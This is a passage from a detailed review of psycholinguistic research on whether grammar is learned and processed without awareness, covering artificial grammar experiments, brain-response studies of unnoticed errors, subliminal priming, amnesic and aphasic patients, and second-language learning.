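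However, crossing out part of a string does not show that a person had a rule in mind. Someone who merely feels that the string is wrong must still cross something out, and will presumably choose the place where the feeling is strongest. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, found that people's judgments about isolated parts of strings could account for how they classified whole strings, but the rules they gave in answer to an open question could not.

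Perruchet and Pacteau gave 58 students a recognition test after they had studied strings. The students rated all 25 pairs that the five letters can form, from 1 (sure the pair had not occurred) to 6 (sure it had). Pairs that had occurred averaged 4.4 and the others 3.3. The researchers then calculated how each student would have scored by rejecting every string that contained a pair she did not recognise. The calculated score was 19, against 17 for the students who had actually judged the strings in the first experiment, so conscious memory for pairs would have been enough to account for their performance.

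The students may not have used what they remembered. In *Implicit Learning*, Paul Reber (not Arthur Reber), Batterink and colleagues reply that healthy people are bound to remember something of what they have studied, whether or not those memories guide their judgments. In support, they can cite Knowlton and Squire (1996), who showed that patients with severe amnesia remember very little of the strings they studied but classify new ones normally.

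*Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) makes the general case against unconscious learning. It sets two conditions that a test of awareness must meet before it can show that learners were unaware. The *information criterion* requires the test to ask about the information that learners really used. A participant who relied on letter pairs may truthfully say, when asked, that she knows no rules, and the experimenter will wrongly record that she is unaware of what she learned. The *sensitivity criterion* requires the test to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. Open questions do badly on this criterion because people recognise many things that they fail to recall unprompted. Shanks and St. John reviewed several kinds of learning experiment, including Reber's, and concluded that none had satisfactorily established unconscious learning.

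These conditions change how many results can be interpreted. In a 1989 study that Shanks and St. John discuss, Mathews and colleagues periodically interrupted participants and asked them to explain to an imaginary partner how to pick out the grammatical strings. Real partners who later received the instructions did worse than the people who had written them, so the writers had apparently not put all their knowledge into words. But writing instructions is a form of unprompted recall, and people mostly wrote down legal pairs and other short sequences.

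Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues (2019), in *Which Neural Network Architecture matches Human Behavior in Artificial Grammar Learning?*, gave people much more practice. Participants classified 480 strings, with feedback after each one. Thirty of them learned one of two grammars of Reber's type. They improved well beyond chance, but none could report any part of the rules. They did better still when the researchers gave them the map of the grammar, so they had not fully mastered it before. These results are good evidence that adults can pick up patterns they cannot state, but weaker evidence that the participants were unaware of everything they used, because the researchers asked about the grammar and the participants may have relied on fragments.

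Small samples make the problem worse. To show that people are unaware, researchers usually report that they did no better than chance on an awareness test, but a weak test given to a few people will often produce that result even when they are aware. *Underpowered Samples, False Negatives, and Unconscious Learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2016) reviewed 73 studies of a different task, in which people search cluttered displays for a target and get faster when a display is repeated. Most of the awareness tests had found no sign of awareness, but the combined results showed that people recognised the repeated displays slightly better than chance, by about 0.3 of a standard deviation. An experiment with 16 participants has only about a one in five chance of detecting an effect that small, and a four in five chance requires more than 80 participants.

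Some researchers instead test whether awareness correlates with learning, reasoning that if conscious knowledge produced the learning, the most aware people would learn best. In 2022, Vadillo and another group of colleagues showed that this approach also fails for the search task, because the measures are so noisy that one should expect almost no correlation even if both depended on the same knowledge.

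These criticisms do not prove that the learning was conscious. Paul Reber and his colleagues note that showing a complete absence of awareness requires proving a universal negative, which is practically impossible. A more sensitive test may also pick up the unconscious knowledge it is supposed to exclude, for example when someone ticks "seen before" because a pair feels vaguely familiar.

Zoltan Dienes and Ryan Scott proposed a way round this in 2005. They distinguished *judgment knowledge*, knowing that a particular string is grammatical, from *structural knowledge*, knowing what about the earlier strings makes it grammatical. After each judgment, their participants said whether it was based on a guess, an intuition, a rule they could state or a memory. A person who says "guess" believes she does not know whether the string is grammatical. If such answers are correct more often than chance,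 both kinds of knowledge are unconscious. A person who says "intuition" knows that the string is grammatical but not why, so only her structural knowledge is unconscious. Participants did better than chance both when they said "guess" and when they said "intuition".

Native speakers report intuition in this sense about phrases like "a green great dragon". Dienes and Scott's method relies on people describing their own minds correctly. A participant with a vague idea about letter pairs might call it an intuition because it seemed too weak to count as a rule. Still, her description is some evidence, and using it avoids the mistake of treating every correct answer on a recognition test as a conscious memory.

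### Syllables and invented articles

Letter pairs may seem a disappointing thing to have learned, but infants appear to use something similar to find words. Fluent speech has no reliable pauses between words, so a baby has to discover where one ends and the next begins. Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants*, played babies two minutes of synthetic speech made of four invented words, such as "golatu" and "daropi", in random order and without a break. The only clue was the *transitional probability*, the chance that one syllable follows another:

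P(la | go) = number of times "go la" occurs ÷ number of times "go" occurs

Inside a word, the probability of the next syllable was 1, since "la" always followed "go". Across a word boundary it was about 1/3, because any of the three other words could follow "golatu". The babies then heard some of the words and some sequences that crossed a boundary, such as "tudaro". On average, they listened to the boundary-crossing sequences for 7.6 seconds and to the words for 6.8, which suggests that the words had become familiar and therefore less interesting.

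The babies had also heard the words more often than the sequences that straddled word boundaries, so they might have been responding only to frequency, but the same researchers later matched the frequencies and got the same result. Eight-month-olds cannot report what they noticed, so the experiment cannot show whether they were aware of what they were learning. It does show that this kind of learning requires neither instruction nor the ability to put a rule into words. However, the babies learned where words begin and end, not how to combine them.

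Grammar also connects forms with meanings, but letter strings have no meaning. John Williams (2005), in *Learning without Awareness*, taught adults four invented articles to use in English sentences. He told them that "gi" and "ro" went with near things and "ul" and "ne" with far ones. He did not tell them that "gi" and "ul" went only with living things and "ro" and "ne" only with lifeless ones. Participants heard sentences containing phrases like "gi dog", said whether the thing was near or far, and repeated the sentence. Later they chose between, say, "gi" and "ro" for a noun they had not heard with either. Both mean "near", so only the hidden rule could help. People who said they had noticed nothing about living things chose correctly about six times in ten.

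This effect is small but interesting, because the right combination was new and participants could not have remembered it. Hama and Leow (2010) tried to replicate it and could not. They had participants think aloud throughout, to detect awareness as it arose and not only in an interview afterwards, and choose among all four articles. Those who showed no awareness of the rule also showed no sign of having learned it. Thinking aloud may have interfered with learning, and choosing among four articles is harder than choosing between two. But Faretta-Stutenberg and Morgan-Short (2011) followed Williams's procedure more closely in their replication and did not find learning without awareness either.

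Leung and Williams (2012) then measured reaction times instead of choices. After people had practised with the articles, the experimenters reversed the hidden rule, which depended on whether objects were alive, without telling them. Even participants who reported no knowledge of the rule slowed down. When the rule depended on the relative size of objects, reversing it made no difference. Perhaps people pick up some meanings more readily than others, and many languages mark the difference between living and lifeless things grammatically. The evidence for learning such a rule without awareness is promising but not secure, because Shanks and St. John's objection still applies: slower responses may reflect faint conscious knowledge that an interview misses.

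### From an hour's learning to a native language

None of these experiments reproduces how a child learns. Most of the participants already had a native language, could read, and spent an hour or so on material that was mostly meaningless. They were right perhaps 60 or 70 per cent of the time, which for a native speaker would mean getting three or four phrases in every ten wrong. A child hears years of speech from people who talk to her because they want something. In *Implicit and Explicit Learning in Psychology and SLA*, Sawyer (1996) reviewed how researchers had applied these ideas to second languages, found mismatches between the concepts and the studies, and advised caution.

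These artificial grammars also differ from the grammars of natural languages, as Chomsky and Miller knew from the start. English allows a clause inside another clause of the same type, as in "the cat that the dog chased meowed", and then another inside that. *Implicit learning of a recursive rule in an artificial grammar* describes two experiments that added a rule of this sort to Reber's grammar. People learned to judge the new strings, but apparently more by recognising chunks than by working out the rule.

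Remembering chunks would give a child some help with adjective order. She hears "little red" and "big blue" often enough to remember them, just as Perruchet and Pacteau's students remembered pairs of letters. But she will also say "little mauve" the first time she needs it, when she has no memory of that pair to guide her. Williams's experiment with articles comes closer to this than the experiments with letter strings do, because his participants had to extend a pattern from some living things to others. However, the evidence for learning without awareness is most fragile for this kind of extension.

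## Brain responses to grammar errors that go unnoticed

People who have spent an hour with an invented grammar may be aware of more than they report, which is hard to check. Native speakers allow a different test because they sometimes miss errors in their own language. If a speaker misses an error but her brain still responds to it, some of her grammar must work without her noticing. The argument about adjectives doesn't require this much, since a speaker who hears "a green great dragon" at least notices that it sounds wrong.

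### How electrodes pick up the response to a word

Active neurons produce tiny voltages that electrodes on the scalp can detect. The response to a single word is too small to distinguish from other brain activity, so researchers show people dozens of sentences of the same type, line up the recordings at the moment the critical word appears, and average them. Activity unrelated to the word is positive in some recordings and negative in others, so it largely cancels out. Averaging 25 recordings, for example, shrinks random noise to about a fifth. The resulting average is called the *event-related potential*. Subtracting the average for correct sentences from the average for incorrect ones shows how the brain responds to the error. The method tracks changes to within thousandths of a second but shows only roughly where in the brain they happen.

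The neuroscientist Angela Friederici proposed an influential model of these responses, which Fromont, Steinhauer and Royle (2020), in *Verbing nouns and nouning verbs*, summarise before attacking it:

| Milliseconds after the word appears | Response | What the brain is doing, according to Friederici |
|---|---|---|
| 100–300 | Early left anterior negativity | Identifying the word's category, such as noun or verb, and building a phrase |
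| 300–500 | Left anterior negativity (LAN) for errors such as "they walks"; N400 for odd meanings | Working out agreement and meaning in parallel |
| 500–1000 | P600 | Combining the results and, if necessary, revising them |

A negativity is a voltage more negative than the one that follows a correct word, and "anterior" means towards the front of the head. The N400 and P600 are named for their polarity and approximate timing. In this model, the earliest response is automatic, while the P600 reflects more controlled processing.

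### Errors that a tone made people miss

In *The Human Brain Processes Syntax in the Absence of Conscious Awareness*, Batterink and Neville (2013) tried to make native English speakers overlook glaring errors. One of their sentences was "We drank Lisa's by brandy the fire in the lobby", which has a preposition after "Lisa's" where a noun should be. The correct version was "We drank Lisa's brandy by the fire in the lobby". Each participant read 280 sentences of these two kinds, half of them incorrect, mixed with 560 others.

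The words appeared one at a time, every 300 milliseconds. During each sentence a short tone sounded, and participants pressed a key as fast as they could to say whether it was low, medium or high. In half of the sentences the tone came 200 milliseconds before the critical word, so people were still busy with the pitch when the error appeared. In the other half it came an average of 1.3 seconds after the word. At the end of each sentence, participants said whether it was grammatical. Batterink and Neville counted an error as detected if the participant rejected the sentence and as undetected if they accepted it.

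People detected 89 per cent of the errors with the late tone but only 51 per cent with the early tone. They wrongly rejected 6 per cent of the correct sentences in each condition, so the early tone did not simply make them answer at random.

Errors that people detected produced the usual pair of responses, a negativity between 100 and 400 milliseconds and later a positivity at the back of the head. Errors that they missed also produced the early negativity. It measured 1.7 microvolts, compared with 0.9 for errors detected despite an early tone and 1.1 for errors detected with a late one, though these differences could be due to chance. Missed errors produced no later positivity. Instead, they produced a second negativity that began at about 540 milliseconds and lasted until the end of the recording. Batterink and Neville, who had not expected this, suggest that noticing an error normally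 stops the process behind the early negativity and starts conscious repair, and that the early process continues if the error goes unnoticed.

The missed errors also seemed to slow people down. People took 712 milliseconds to classify a tone that preceded a missed error and 678 milliseconds to classify one that preceded a correct word, although they accepted the sentence in both cases. Batterink and Neville take this as a sign that the error disrupted processing without people noticing. But a tone that happened to be hard to classify could have both slowed the response and made people more likely to miss the error that followed. Trials with missed errors would then include more slow responses even if the errors themselves did not slow people down.

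Batterink and Neville analysed data from only 24 of the 45 people they tested. They excluded two who had not finished and 19 who had fewer than 13 usable trials in at least one condition. The minimum-trial rule excluded anyone who noticed nearly every error despite the tone.

It is also unclear whether participants were completely unaware of the errors they missed. A participant read six more words after "by" before answering, so she might have noticed something odd and forgotten it, or faintly sensed a problem and decided to let it pass. Asking how confident she was, or whether she was guessing, as Dienes and Scott did with letter strings, would have helped to distinguish these cases from complete unawareness. The missing late positivity suggests that people did not often notice an error and then forget it, but only if that response always accompanies noticing. *Neuroelectric Correlates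 of Perceptual Awareness During the Auditory Attentional Blink*, which concerns sounds that people sometimes fail to hear, also points out that a brain response that seems to mark awareness may instead reflect fluctuating attention.

### Doubts about the early response

Before comparing two averages, researchers choose a *baseline*, a short stretch of recording before the critical word, and subtract its average voltage from everything that follows. This removes slow drifts, but it can also create a false effect when the preceding words differ. Suppose the baseline voltage is one microvolt higher in the incorrect sentences than in the correct ones, for reasons unrelated to grammar. Subtracting the baseline then lowers the whole curve for incorrect sentences by an extra microvolt, which looks like an early negativity of about the size that Batterink and Neville found.

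Karsten Steinhauer and John Drury made this objection in 2012, in a review of research on errors of word category. Fromont and colleagues report that fewer than half of the studies reviewed had found the earliest negativity, and that most of the evidence for it came from a design in which different words preceded the error and the correct word. They then ran a more careful experiment with 36 speakers of Quebec French. They created errors by swapping nouns and verbs, and matched the words immediately before the errors and the correct words. The brain responded to both in the same way for the first 300 milliseconds, after which the errors produced an N400 and a P600.

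Batterink and Neville's sentences have the weakness that Steinhauer and Drury described, since "Lisa's" precedes "by" in one version and "brandy" precedes it in the other. Worse, an effect of the preceding word should appear whether or not the participant notices the error, which is exactly the pattern they found. They discuss the problem and answer that the differences before the critical word were small, brief and inconsistent across conditions. That is reassuring but not decisive. (Fromont and colleagues' result does not refute theirs either, because the critical words were nouns and verbs, not prepositions, and half of the window in which a preposition might show an effect is hard to compare.)

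There are also problems with the evidence for the slightly later LAN. Tanner (2015), in *On the left anterior negativity (LAN) in electrophysiological studies of morphosyntactic agreement*, re-examined recordings from 40 people who had read sentences such as "The winner of the big trophy are…". The group average showed a negativity on the left followed by a P600. But individually, 31 people responded mainly with a P600 and nine mainly with an N400. The N400 was strongest in the middle of the head and the P600 on the right, so when Tanner averaged everyone together, the two cancelled out except on the left, leaving what looked like a LAN.

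Other researchers have found the LAN in individuals. Fromont and colleagues cite an analysis by Caffarra and colleagues in which 55 per cent of 80 people showed a genuine LAN. In *Gateway to Syntax*, Martin-Loeches, Sommer and colleagues (2026) used data from 76 people to trace the LAN to the left frontal operculum, a fold of the brain near the traditional language area. They concede that the LAN varies considerably between studies and is sometimes absent. Because they chose data in which it was clearly present, their analysis cannot show how common it is.

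For the question of awareness, whether the error caused the early response matters much more than whether that response is a LAN or an N400. The P600 is much more dependable than the early response. Tanner reports that it occurs in nearly every language and task, and calculates from his data that a group of ten people would show it nine times out of ten. But Batterink and Neville did not find a P600 for missed errors.

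### Words that nobody saw

Researchers can also prevent awareness by hiding the words themselves. In Berkovitch and Dehaene (2019), *Subliminal syntactic priming*, French speakers saw a word for 33 milliseconds between meaningless patterns that made it invisible. They then saw a second, visible word and had to say as quickly as possible whether it was a noun or a verb. The experimenters chose words in similar-looking pairs, such as "écuyer" (rider) and "écumer" (to skim), so that participants could not rely on spelling to tell nouns from verbs.

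In the first experiment, the 16 usable participants responded 6 milliseconds faster when the hidden word belonged to the same category as the visible one. In the second, with 19 participants, the gain was 7 milliseconds. When the first word was visible instead of hidden, the gains were 29 and 18 milliseconds. Afterwards, the participants tried to guess whether each hidden word was a noun or a verb. They were right 50.6 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 45.5 per cent in the second, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

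This is a better test of awareness than a question at the end of a sentence. Participants were asked for the same information that affected their speed, which meets Shanks and St. John's information criterion, and they had to answer even if they thought they had seen nothing. The test may not have been sensitive enough, however, because a group of 16 may score at chance even if a few members can see something. Both effects were also only just statistically significant. Still, all five of Berkovitch and Dehaene's experiments showed an effect of hidden words, which would be surprising if there were none.

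The later experiments show that the effect is limited. A hidden article sped up the response to a noun, as expected if the brain were preparing for a phrase like "the lemon". But a hidden plural word also helped people recognise another plural when the two made an ungrammatical phrase, as in "they lemons". So the brain can register that an unseen word is plural, or a noun, without necessarily checking whether it fits the next word.

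Word endings had a separate influence. Many French verbs end in -er, and people classified verbs with that ending 84 milliseconds faster than nouns with it. In the second experiment, the endings of hidden words also biased responses. Berkovitch and Dehaene explain this by proposing that the brain quickly guesses a word's category from its ending while a slower search of memory finds the category and overrides the guess. The brain may therefore weigh cues that can conflict, even without awareness. This is closer to Smolensky's soft constraints than to the single rule that the argument about adjectives suggests.

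In *The Automatic but Flexible and Content-Dependent Nature of Syntax*, Jiménez-Ortega, Badaya and colleagues (2021) had 26 Spanish speakers read sentences such as "La radio emite noticias" (the radio broadcasts news). An adjective flashed between the noun and the verb, too briefly to see. It was either singular, to match "radio", or wrongly plural. In a test afterwards, no participant reported seeing it. When the hidden adjective was wrong and the rest of the sentence was right, a negativity resembling the LAN appeared between 330 and 430 milliseconds, followed by a weak positivity resembling a P600.

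If a hidden error can produce a P600, that response does not always require awareness. But the positivity appeared in only one of two statistical analyses, and the researchers advise caution. The negativity is harder to explain. It depended on whether the visible verb was correct, yet the paper's discussion puts that verb 390 milliseconds after the hidden adjective, when more than half of the period in which the researchers measured the negativity had passed. Another passage implies that the verb came much earlier, which would remove the difficulty. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the brain detects a clash with a word that nobody saw.

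### Unconscious but not rigid

An unconscious process can still change with the circumstances. So even if grammatical processing is unconscious, it need not be what Fodor and others thought it was, a kind of reflex closed off from whatever else a person knows or feels.

In an earlier experiment, Jiménez-Ortega, Espuny and colleagues (2017, *Subliminal Emotional Words Impact Syntactic Processing*) made the error visible and hid a positive, negative or neutral adjective just before it. The hidden adjective was always grammatically correct. After a neutral adjective, agreement errors produced a LAN and then a P600. After a negative one, the LAN disappeared and the P600 began earlier. After a positive one, an N400-like response replaced the LAN. If this is right, a word that readers do not see can change how their brains process the grammar of visible words.

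The details of this experiment are shaky. The researchers had to exclude 11 of 35 participants because they had noticed hidden words, the negative words were more arousing than the others, and the overall test behind the N400 result fell short of significance. But Martin-Loeches and colleagues also cite other studies that support the general idea, in which the LAN changed when another person was in the room or when a sentence contained information about the reader. Batterink and Neville's result doesn't require a reflex either, since it suggests only that one response to an error can occur without the person reporting the error.

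### Whole phrases, sleep and anaesthesia

In 2012 Asael Sklar and colleagues made a much bolder claim, that people can read entire sentences unconsciously. They used *continuous flash suppression*, in which flickering patterns shown to one eye keep a person from seeing what is shown to the other. People became aware of sentences with odd meanings sooner than they did of ordinary ones, suggesting that the brain had already understood them.

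Rabagliati, Robertson and Carmel (2018), in *The importance of awareness for understanding language*, tried to replicate and extend this in ten studies with samples large enough to detect a real effect. They found no sign that people understood a phrase, or even a single word, without awareness. People did respond unconsciously to simpler properties, such as sentence length and whether the alphabet was familiar. The researchers also simulated such data and showed how a common way of discarding extreme results can produce false positives.

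A brain-imaging study, *Neural Correlates of Subliminal Language Processing* (Axelrod, Bar and colleagues, 2014), had seemed to support unconscious reading of whole phrases. It also used flash suppression and, according to Berkovitch and Dehaene, found slightly more activity in language areas for hidden sentences than for hidden lists of invented words. But only the sentences contained real words, so the difference could come from familiar words instead of grammar. Rabagliati and colleagues' failure to replicate seriously weakens the case for unconscious reading of whole phrases. It does less to weaken the case for the narrower effects of noun, verb and plural, because Rabagliati and colleagues tested meaning, and flash suppression may block more of the signal than a brief mask does.

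Sleep and anaesthesia remove awareness more thoroughly than a tone does. *Episodic long-term memory formation during slow-wave sleep* (2024) reports that people who heard pairs of invented words and translations during deep sleep could still retrieve some of the associations 36 hours later. However, the task involved learning what words mean rather than applying grammar.

A team at Baylor College of Medicine recorded from hundreds of individual neurons during epilepsy surgery under general anaesthesia. The college's *Researchers discover advanced language processing in the unconscious human brain* reports that they placed fine probes in the hippocampus, a region associated with memory. Isaacs-Thomas (2026), in *ICYMI*, writes that the study had seven patients and that the region seemed able to make predictions from patterns while they were unconscious. The Debrief adds that the researchers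 compared this with how language models predict the next word. The comparison is loose, because many systems make predictions, and predicting speech does not require a grammar like a speaker's. All the patients had received the anaesthetic propofol, so the result may not extend to sleep or coma. Still, it is some evidence that language processing does not stop entirely when a person loses consciousness.

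### Effort, awareness and the late response

Experiments with errors may also give a misleading picture of ordinary comprehension. Gouvea and colleagues (2010) warn that the brain's response to a mistake need not reflect how it processes a correct sentence, and that researchers have to establish the connection. Brain scanners, which measure changes in blood flow, can record responses to correct sentences. *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network* notes that language areas respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of words, even when the sentences are nonsense in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". These areas are therefore sensitive to structure as well as to meaning.

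A different set of regions becomes active in many kinds of demanding work, such as mental arithmetic. Diachek, Fedorenko and colleagues (2020) combined 30 imaging experiments to test whether understanding language uses these regions too. The regions responded when participants had to perform a task on what they read or heard, but not much when participants simply read or listened. This fits Kahneman's view that understanding a simple sentence takes little effort, but it isn't direct evidence about awareness.

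*Eliciting ERP Components for Morphosyntactic Agreement Mismatches in Perfectly Grammatical Sentences* reports that some researchers think the P600 reflects sorting items into categories, such as acceptable and unacceptable. Batterink and Neville's participants had to judge every sentence. If the P600 reflects that judgment, it is hardly surprising that it appeared only when they rejected the sentence. Others interpret the P600 as conscious repair, or even as implicit grammatical processing.

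On any of these readings, deciding that a sentence is wrong and working out how to fix it seem to require awareness, or at least to occur with it. The evidence for processing without awareness is strongest for an earlier, simpler step, registering that a word is a noun or a plural. People probably also detect without awareness that a word does not fit the phrase, but the evidence for this depends on an early brain response whose cause is disputed. There is currently no good evidence that people can understand whole phrases they have not consciously seen. Adjective order presumably involves the middle step, fitting a word into a phrase, but none of these experiments tested it, and "a green great dragon" is a much subtler error than "Lisa's by brandy".

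## Patients, second-language learners and differences between native speakers

*Declarative memory* is the memory for facts and events, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France. *Procedural memory* is the memory for skills, such as riding a bicycle, which people can perform but find hard to put into words. Native speakers can use their grammar but rarely state it, so grammar seems to depend on procedural memory. Researchers can test this in people with amnesia, because damage to the hippocampus or regions connected with it can ruin declarative memory and leave procedural memory largely intact. A person with amnesia should therefore still be able to learn and use any grammar that does not depend on remembering facts.

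### Learning a grammar without remembering the examples

Knowlton, Ramus and Squire (1992), in *Intact Artificial Grammar Learning in Amnesia*, had 13 amnesic patients and 14 healthy people study letter strings generated by a grammar of Reber's type. The patients classified new strings as well as the healthy group did, but were worse at recognising the strings they had studied. They were also worse at classifying new strings when the researchers told both groups to compare each one with the studied strings. Declarative memory therefore seems necessary for deliberate comparison but not for the usual way of classifying strings.

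Perruchet and Pacteau objected that people can succeed at this task by consciously remembering common letter pairs. Knowlton and Squire addressed this by choosing test strings so that familiar pairs and triples appeared about as often in the ungrammatical strings as in the grammatical ones. Their 11 patients accepted 62.5 per cent of the grammatical strings and 43.8 per cent of the ungrammatical ones, while 18 healthy people accepted 63.5 and 41.5 per cent. In two further experiments, the patients remembered the pairs and triples less well than healthy people but could still classify strings written in new letters. If people classified strings by consciously remembering letter pairs, the patients should have classified them less well too.

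This evidence is not quite conclusive, because the patients' memory was poor but not absent. On a standard test with repeated study, they recognised 86 per cent of the words, compared with 97 per cent for healthy people. Recognising a particular string takes a sharp memory of it, but blurred memories of many strings may be enough to sense that a new one resembles them in general. Computer simulations with a single store of badly recorded memories can also classify strings well while recognising them poorly. Groups of 11 and 18 are also too small to rule out a modest difference between patients and healthy people.

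Tests of amnesic patients' native grammar are also hard to interpret, because the patients had learned the language long before they lost their memories. The best-known amnesic patient, H.M., had brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953. Kensinger, Ullman and Corkin (2001), in *Bilateral medial temporal lobe damage does not affect lexical or grammatical processing*, found that his grammar was normal for his age and education. His knowledge of words was also normal, and word meanings are a standard example of declarative knowledge. Old declarative memories gradually become independent of the hippocampus, so H.M. could have kept his grammar even if he had first learned it through declarative memory.

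Other researchers doubt that his grammar was normal. MacKay, Johnson and Hadley (2013), in *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia II*, report that he made more uncorrected errors than other people when he put together new sentences, such as calling a man "her". He never made such gender errors with proper names.

### Reusing a sentence that one has forgotten

Speakers tend to repeat sentence structures they have just used or heard. After "the man is helped by the woman", they are more likely to describe an unrelated picture with another passive. This tendency, called *syntactic priming*, requires the brain to keep some information about the structure for a while.

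Ferreira, Bock and colleagues (2008), in *Memory for Syntax Despite Amnesia*, tested whether speakers reuse a sentence's structure because they have a declarative memory of the sentence. Participants heard a sentence and repeated it, then repeated up to ten unrelated sentences and described a picture. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Un-total Recall*, they next heard a test sentence and said whether it was identical to the first. Amnesic patients reused the first sentence's structure as much as healthy speakers did, but were worse at recognising the sentence. The result was surprising because researchers had thought that procedural memory could not retain anything as abstract as sentence structure. However, the experiment had only four patients, whose amnesia had different causes, and four healthy people.

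In *The role of nondeclarative memory in the skill for language*, Heyselaar, Segaert and colleagues (2017) tested a larger and more uniform group of 17 people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe amnesia that usually follows chronic alcoholism and vitamin B1 deficiency. Participants described coloured pictures of actions such as helping or pushing. They always had to name the green person first, which sometimes forced them to use a passive. They then described a grey picture however they liked. After a passive, the patients' use of passives rose 12.6 percentage points above their usual rate.

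Heyselaar and colleagues say this shows "unequivocally" that nondeclarative memory, which includes procedural memory, supports priming. But the 17 healthy people of the same age increased their use of passives by only 1.7 points, which could be chance, and another 54 older people showed no effect. These people presumably had working procedural memories, so they should have shown priming too. The researchers suggest that priming weakens with age or that declarative memory interferes with it in healthy older people, but they did not design the experiment to test either idea. *The role of explicit memory in syntactic persistence* (Zhang, Bernolet and Hartsuiker, 2020) describes a widely held compromise in which an implicit learning process and explicit memory both contribute to priming. The patients show that priming can happen without a good memory of the sentence, which is compatible with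 this compromise.

### Judging sentences without understanding them

Aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, can impair some language abilities while sparing others that normally go with them. In 1983 Marcia Linebarger, Myrna Schwartz and Eleanor Saffran tested four patients who spoke haltingly, left out many grammatical words and often misunderstood sentences in which only the grammar shows who did what to whom. The four could still tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones for most of the constructions tested, though they had trouble with a few, such as matching a tag like "didn't she?" to the subject of the sentence. These results counted against the then common view among psychologists that such patients had lost their grammar.

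Linebarger and her colleagues concluded that the patients still had much of their grammatical knowledge but could not use it to work out meaning. Another possibility is that judging a sentence requires less than fully understanding it, since one can reject many bad sentences after noticing that two nearby words don't fit. *Planning sentence production in aphasia* adds some evidence from speech. People with aphasia produced more passives as they kept hearing them during an experiment, although the immediate effect of hearing one was not reliable. Researchers who test speakers in only one way can therefore easily underestimate what they know.

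### Two memory systems for language

The neuroscientist Michael Ullman has built these observations into a general theory, the *declarative/procedural model*. He proposes that language relies on the same two memory systems as everything else people learn:

| | Declarative memory | Procedural memory |
|---|---|---|
| Main brain regions | Hippocampus and its neighbours | Basal ganglia and connected frontal areas |
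| Learning | Fast, sometimes from one example | Slow, through repetition |
| Native language | Words and irregular forms such as "went" | Combining words, and regular forms such as "walked" |
| Language learned as an adult | Words and, at first, much of the grammar | Grammar, after enough practice |

On this view, procedural memory suits grammar because it handles sequences and hierarchies. *Behavioral Signatures of Memory Resources for Language* notes that Ullman also assigns procedural memory some of the rules for combining sounds. Some supporting evidence comes from patients. Heyselaar and colleagues mention that people with Parkinson's disease, which damages the basal ganglia, have difficulty producing regular word endings. People with one progressive disease of the left temporal lobe instead lose the meanings of single words.

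The model defines each system by its place in the brain, not by whether people are aware of what it holds. People can usually become conscious of what is in declarative memory, but a finding that grammar draws on declarative memory would not by itself show that speakers are aware of the rules they use.

The model also predicts that people with good procedural memories will tend to be good at grammar. Hamrick, Lum and Ullman (2018) tested this by combining the results of earlier studies, which had 665 participants in total, according to Georgetown University Medical Center's *Language is Learned in Brain Circuits that Predate Humans*. According to their abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, vocabulary was linked only to declarative memory, but grammar was linked to both systems, both in children learning their first language and in adults learning a second.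 Among the adults, grammar was linked to declarative memory in less experienced learners and to procedural memory in more experienced ones, as Ullman's model predicts.

Llompart and Dąbrowska (2020), in *Explicit but Not Implicit Memory Predicts Ultimate Attainment in the Native Language*, are less impressed, pointing out that the average correlation between grammar and procedural learning was only 0.27. Differences in procedural learning therefore account for about 7 per cent of the differences in grammar (0.27 squared). Several studies of children had found no relation.

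A correlation may also be weak because the test is unreliable. Researchers usually measure procedural learning with a *serial reaction time task*, in which a symbol jumps between four positions and participants press the matching key. The symbol follows a hidden sequence, and participants who learn the sequence slow down when the movements become random. Llompart and Dąbrowska report how closely people's scores on the two halves of such a test agree. The figure was a respectable 0.79 for versions with a fixed, repeating sequence, but between 0.33 and 0.44 for versions with a probabilistic one.

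An unreliable test limits the correlation that researchers can expect to see:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose procedural learning and grammar truly correlate at 0.5, and the learning test has a reliability of 0.4 and the grammar test 0.9. The expected correlation between the test scores is then 0.5 times the square root of 0.4 × 0.9, which is 0.3. Using the fixed sequence would make the learning test more reliable, but also more likely to measure explicit learning, because people may consciously notice a sequence that keeps repeating.

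### Learning from rules and learning from examples

Studies of adults learning a second language can test whether being able to state a rule makes a lasting difference. In *Second Language Processing Shows Increased Native-Like Neural Responses after Months of No Exposure* (2012), Morgan-Short, Finger and colleagues used an invented language, Brocanto2, in which people describe moves in a computer board game. Its articles and adjectives follow the noun, and the verb comes after both nouns. "Blom neimo lu neep li praz" means "The square blom-piece switches with the neep-piece."

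In 13.5 minutes of training, ten English speakers heard explanations of the grammar with examples, and nine heard only examples. Both groups then practised intensively, with the same feedback, by carrying out moves they heard and describing moves they saw. They returned about five months later, having had no contact with the language. They understood 72 per cent of the sentences in the first practice block, but a short warm-up brought them back above 90 per cent. Neither the kind of training nor the five-month gap made any detectable difference to how well they judged sentences.

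Their brain responses did change after the gap. In both groups, word-order errors produced a stronger P600 and an earlier negativity at the front of the head than before. Only the people who had learned from examples alone showed a negativity on the left between 300 and 500 milliseconds, which the researchers consider typical of native speakers. They suggest that during the months away, some declarative knowledge faded and procedural knowledge became more firmly established.

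The experiment avoids the baseline problem in Batterink and Neville's study, because the words before the errors matched those in correct sentences. But it compared groups of nine and ten people over many electrodes and time windows, which makes chance differences likely. Brocanto2 has no native speakers, so "native-like" means similar to responses that other studies found in other languages, and those responses are themselves disputed. Learners who heard only examples may also have worked out some rules, so their knowledge was not necessarily implicit.

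Learners and native speakers can judge sentences with similar accuracy but process them differently. Mueller, Oberecker and Friederici (2009), in *Syntactic learning by mere exposure*, played Italian sentences to people who knew no Italian. The sentences had a dependency between two separated parts, as in "sta arrivando" (is arriving) and "può arrivare" (can arrive). After four short learning phases without feedback, the learners judged 89 per cent of the sentences correctly, compared with 99 per cent for native speakers. Errors produced an N400-like negativity in both groups, but only the native speakers then showed a P600. Mueller and colleagues infer that the native speakers applied a rule while the learners compared word forms. This is one reasonable reading, but a P600 may show only that someone has noticed a problem and is dealing with it.

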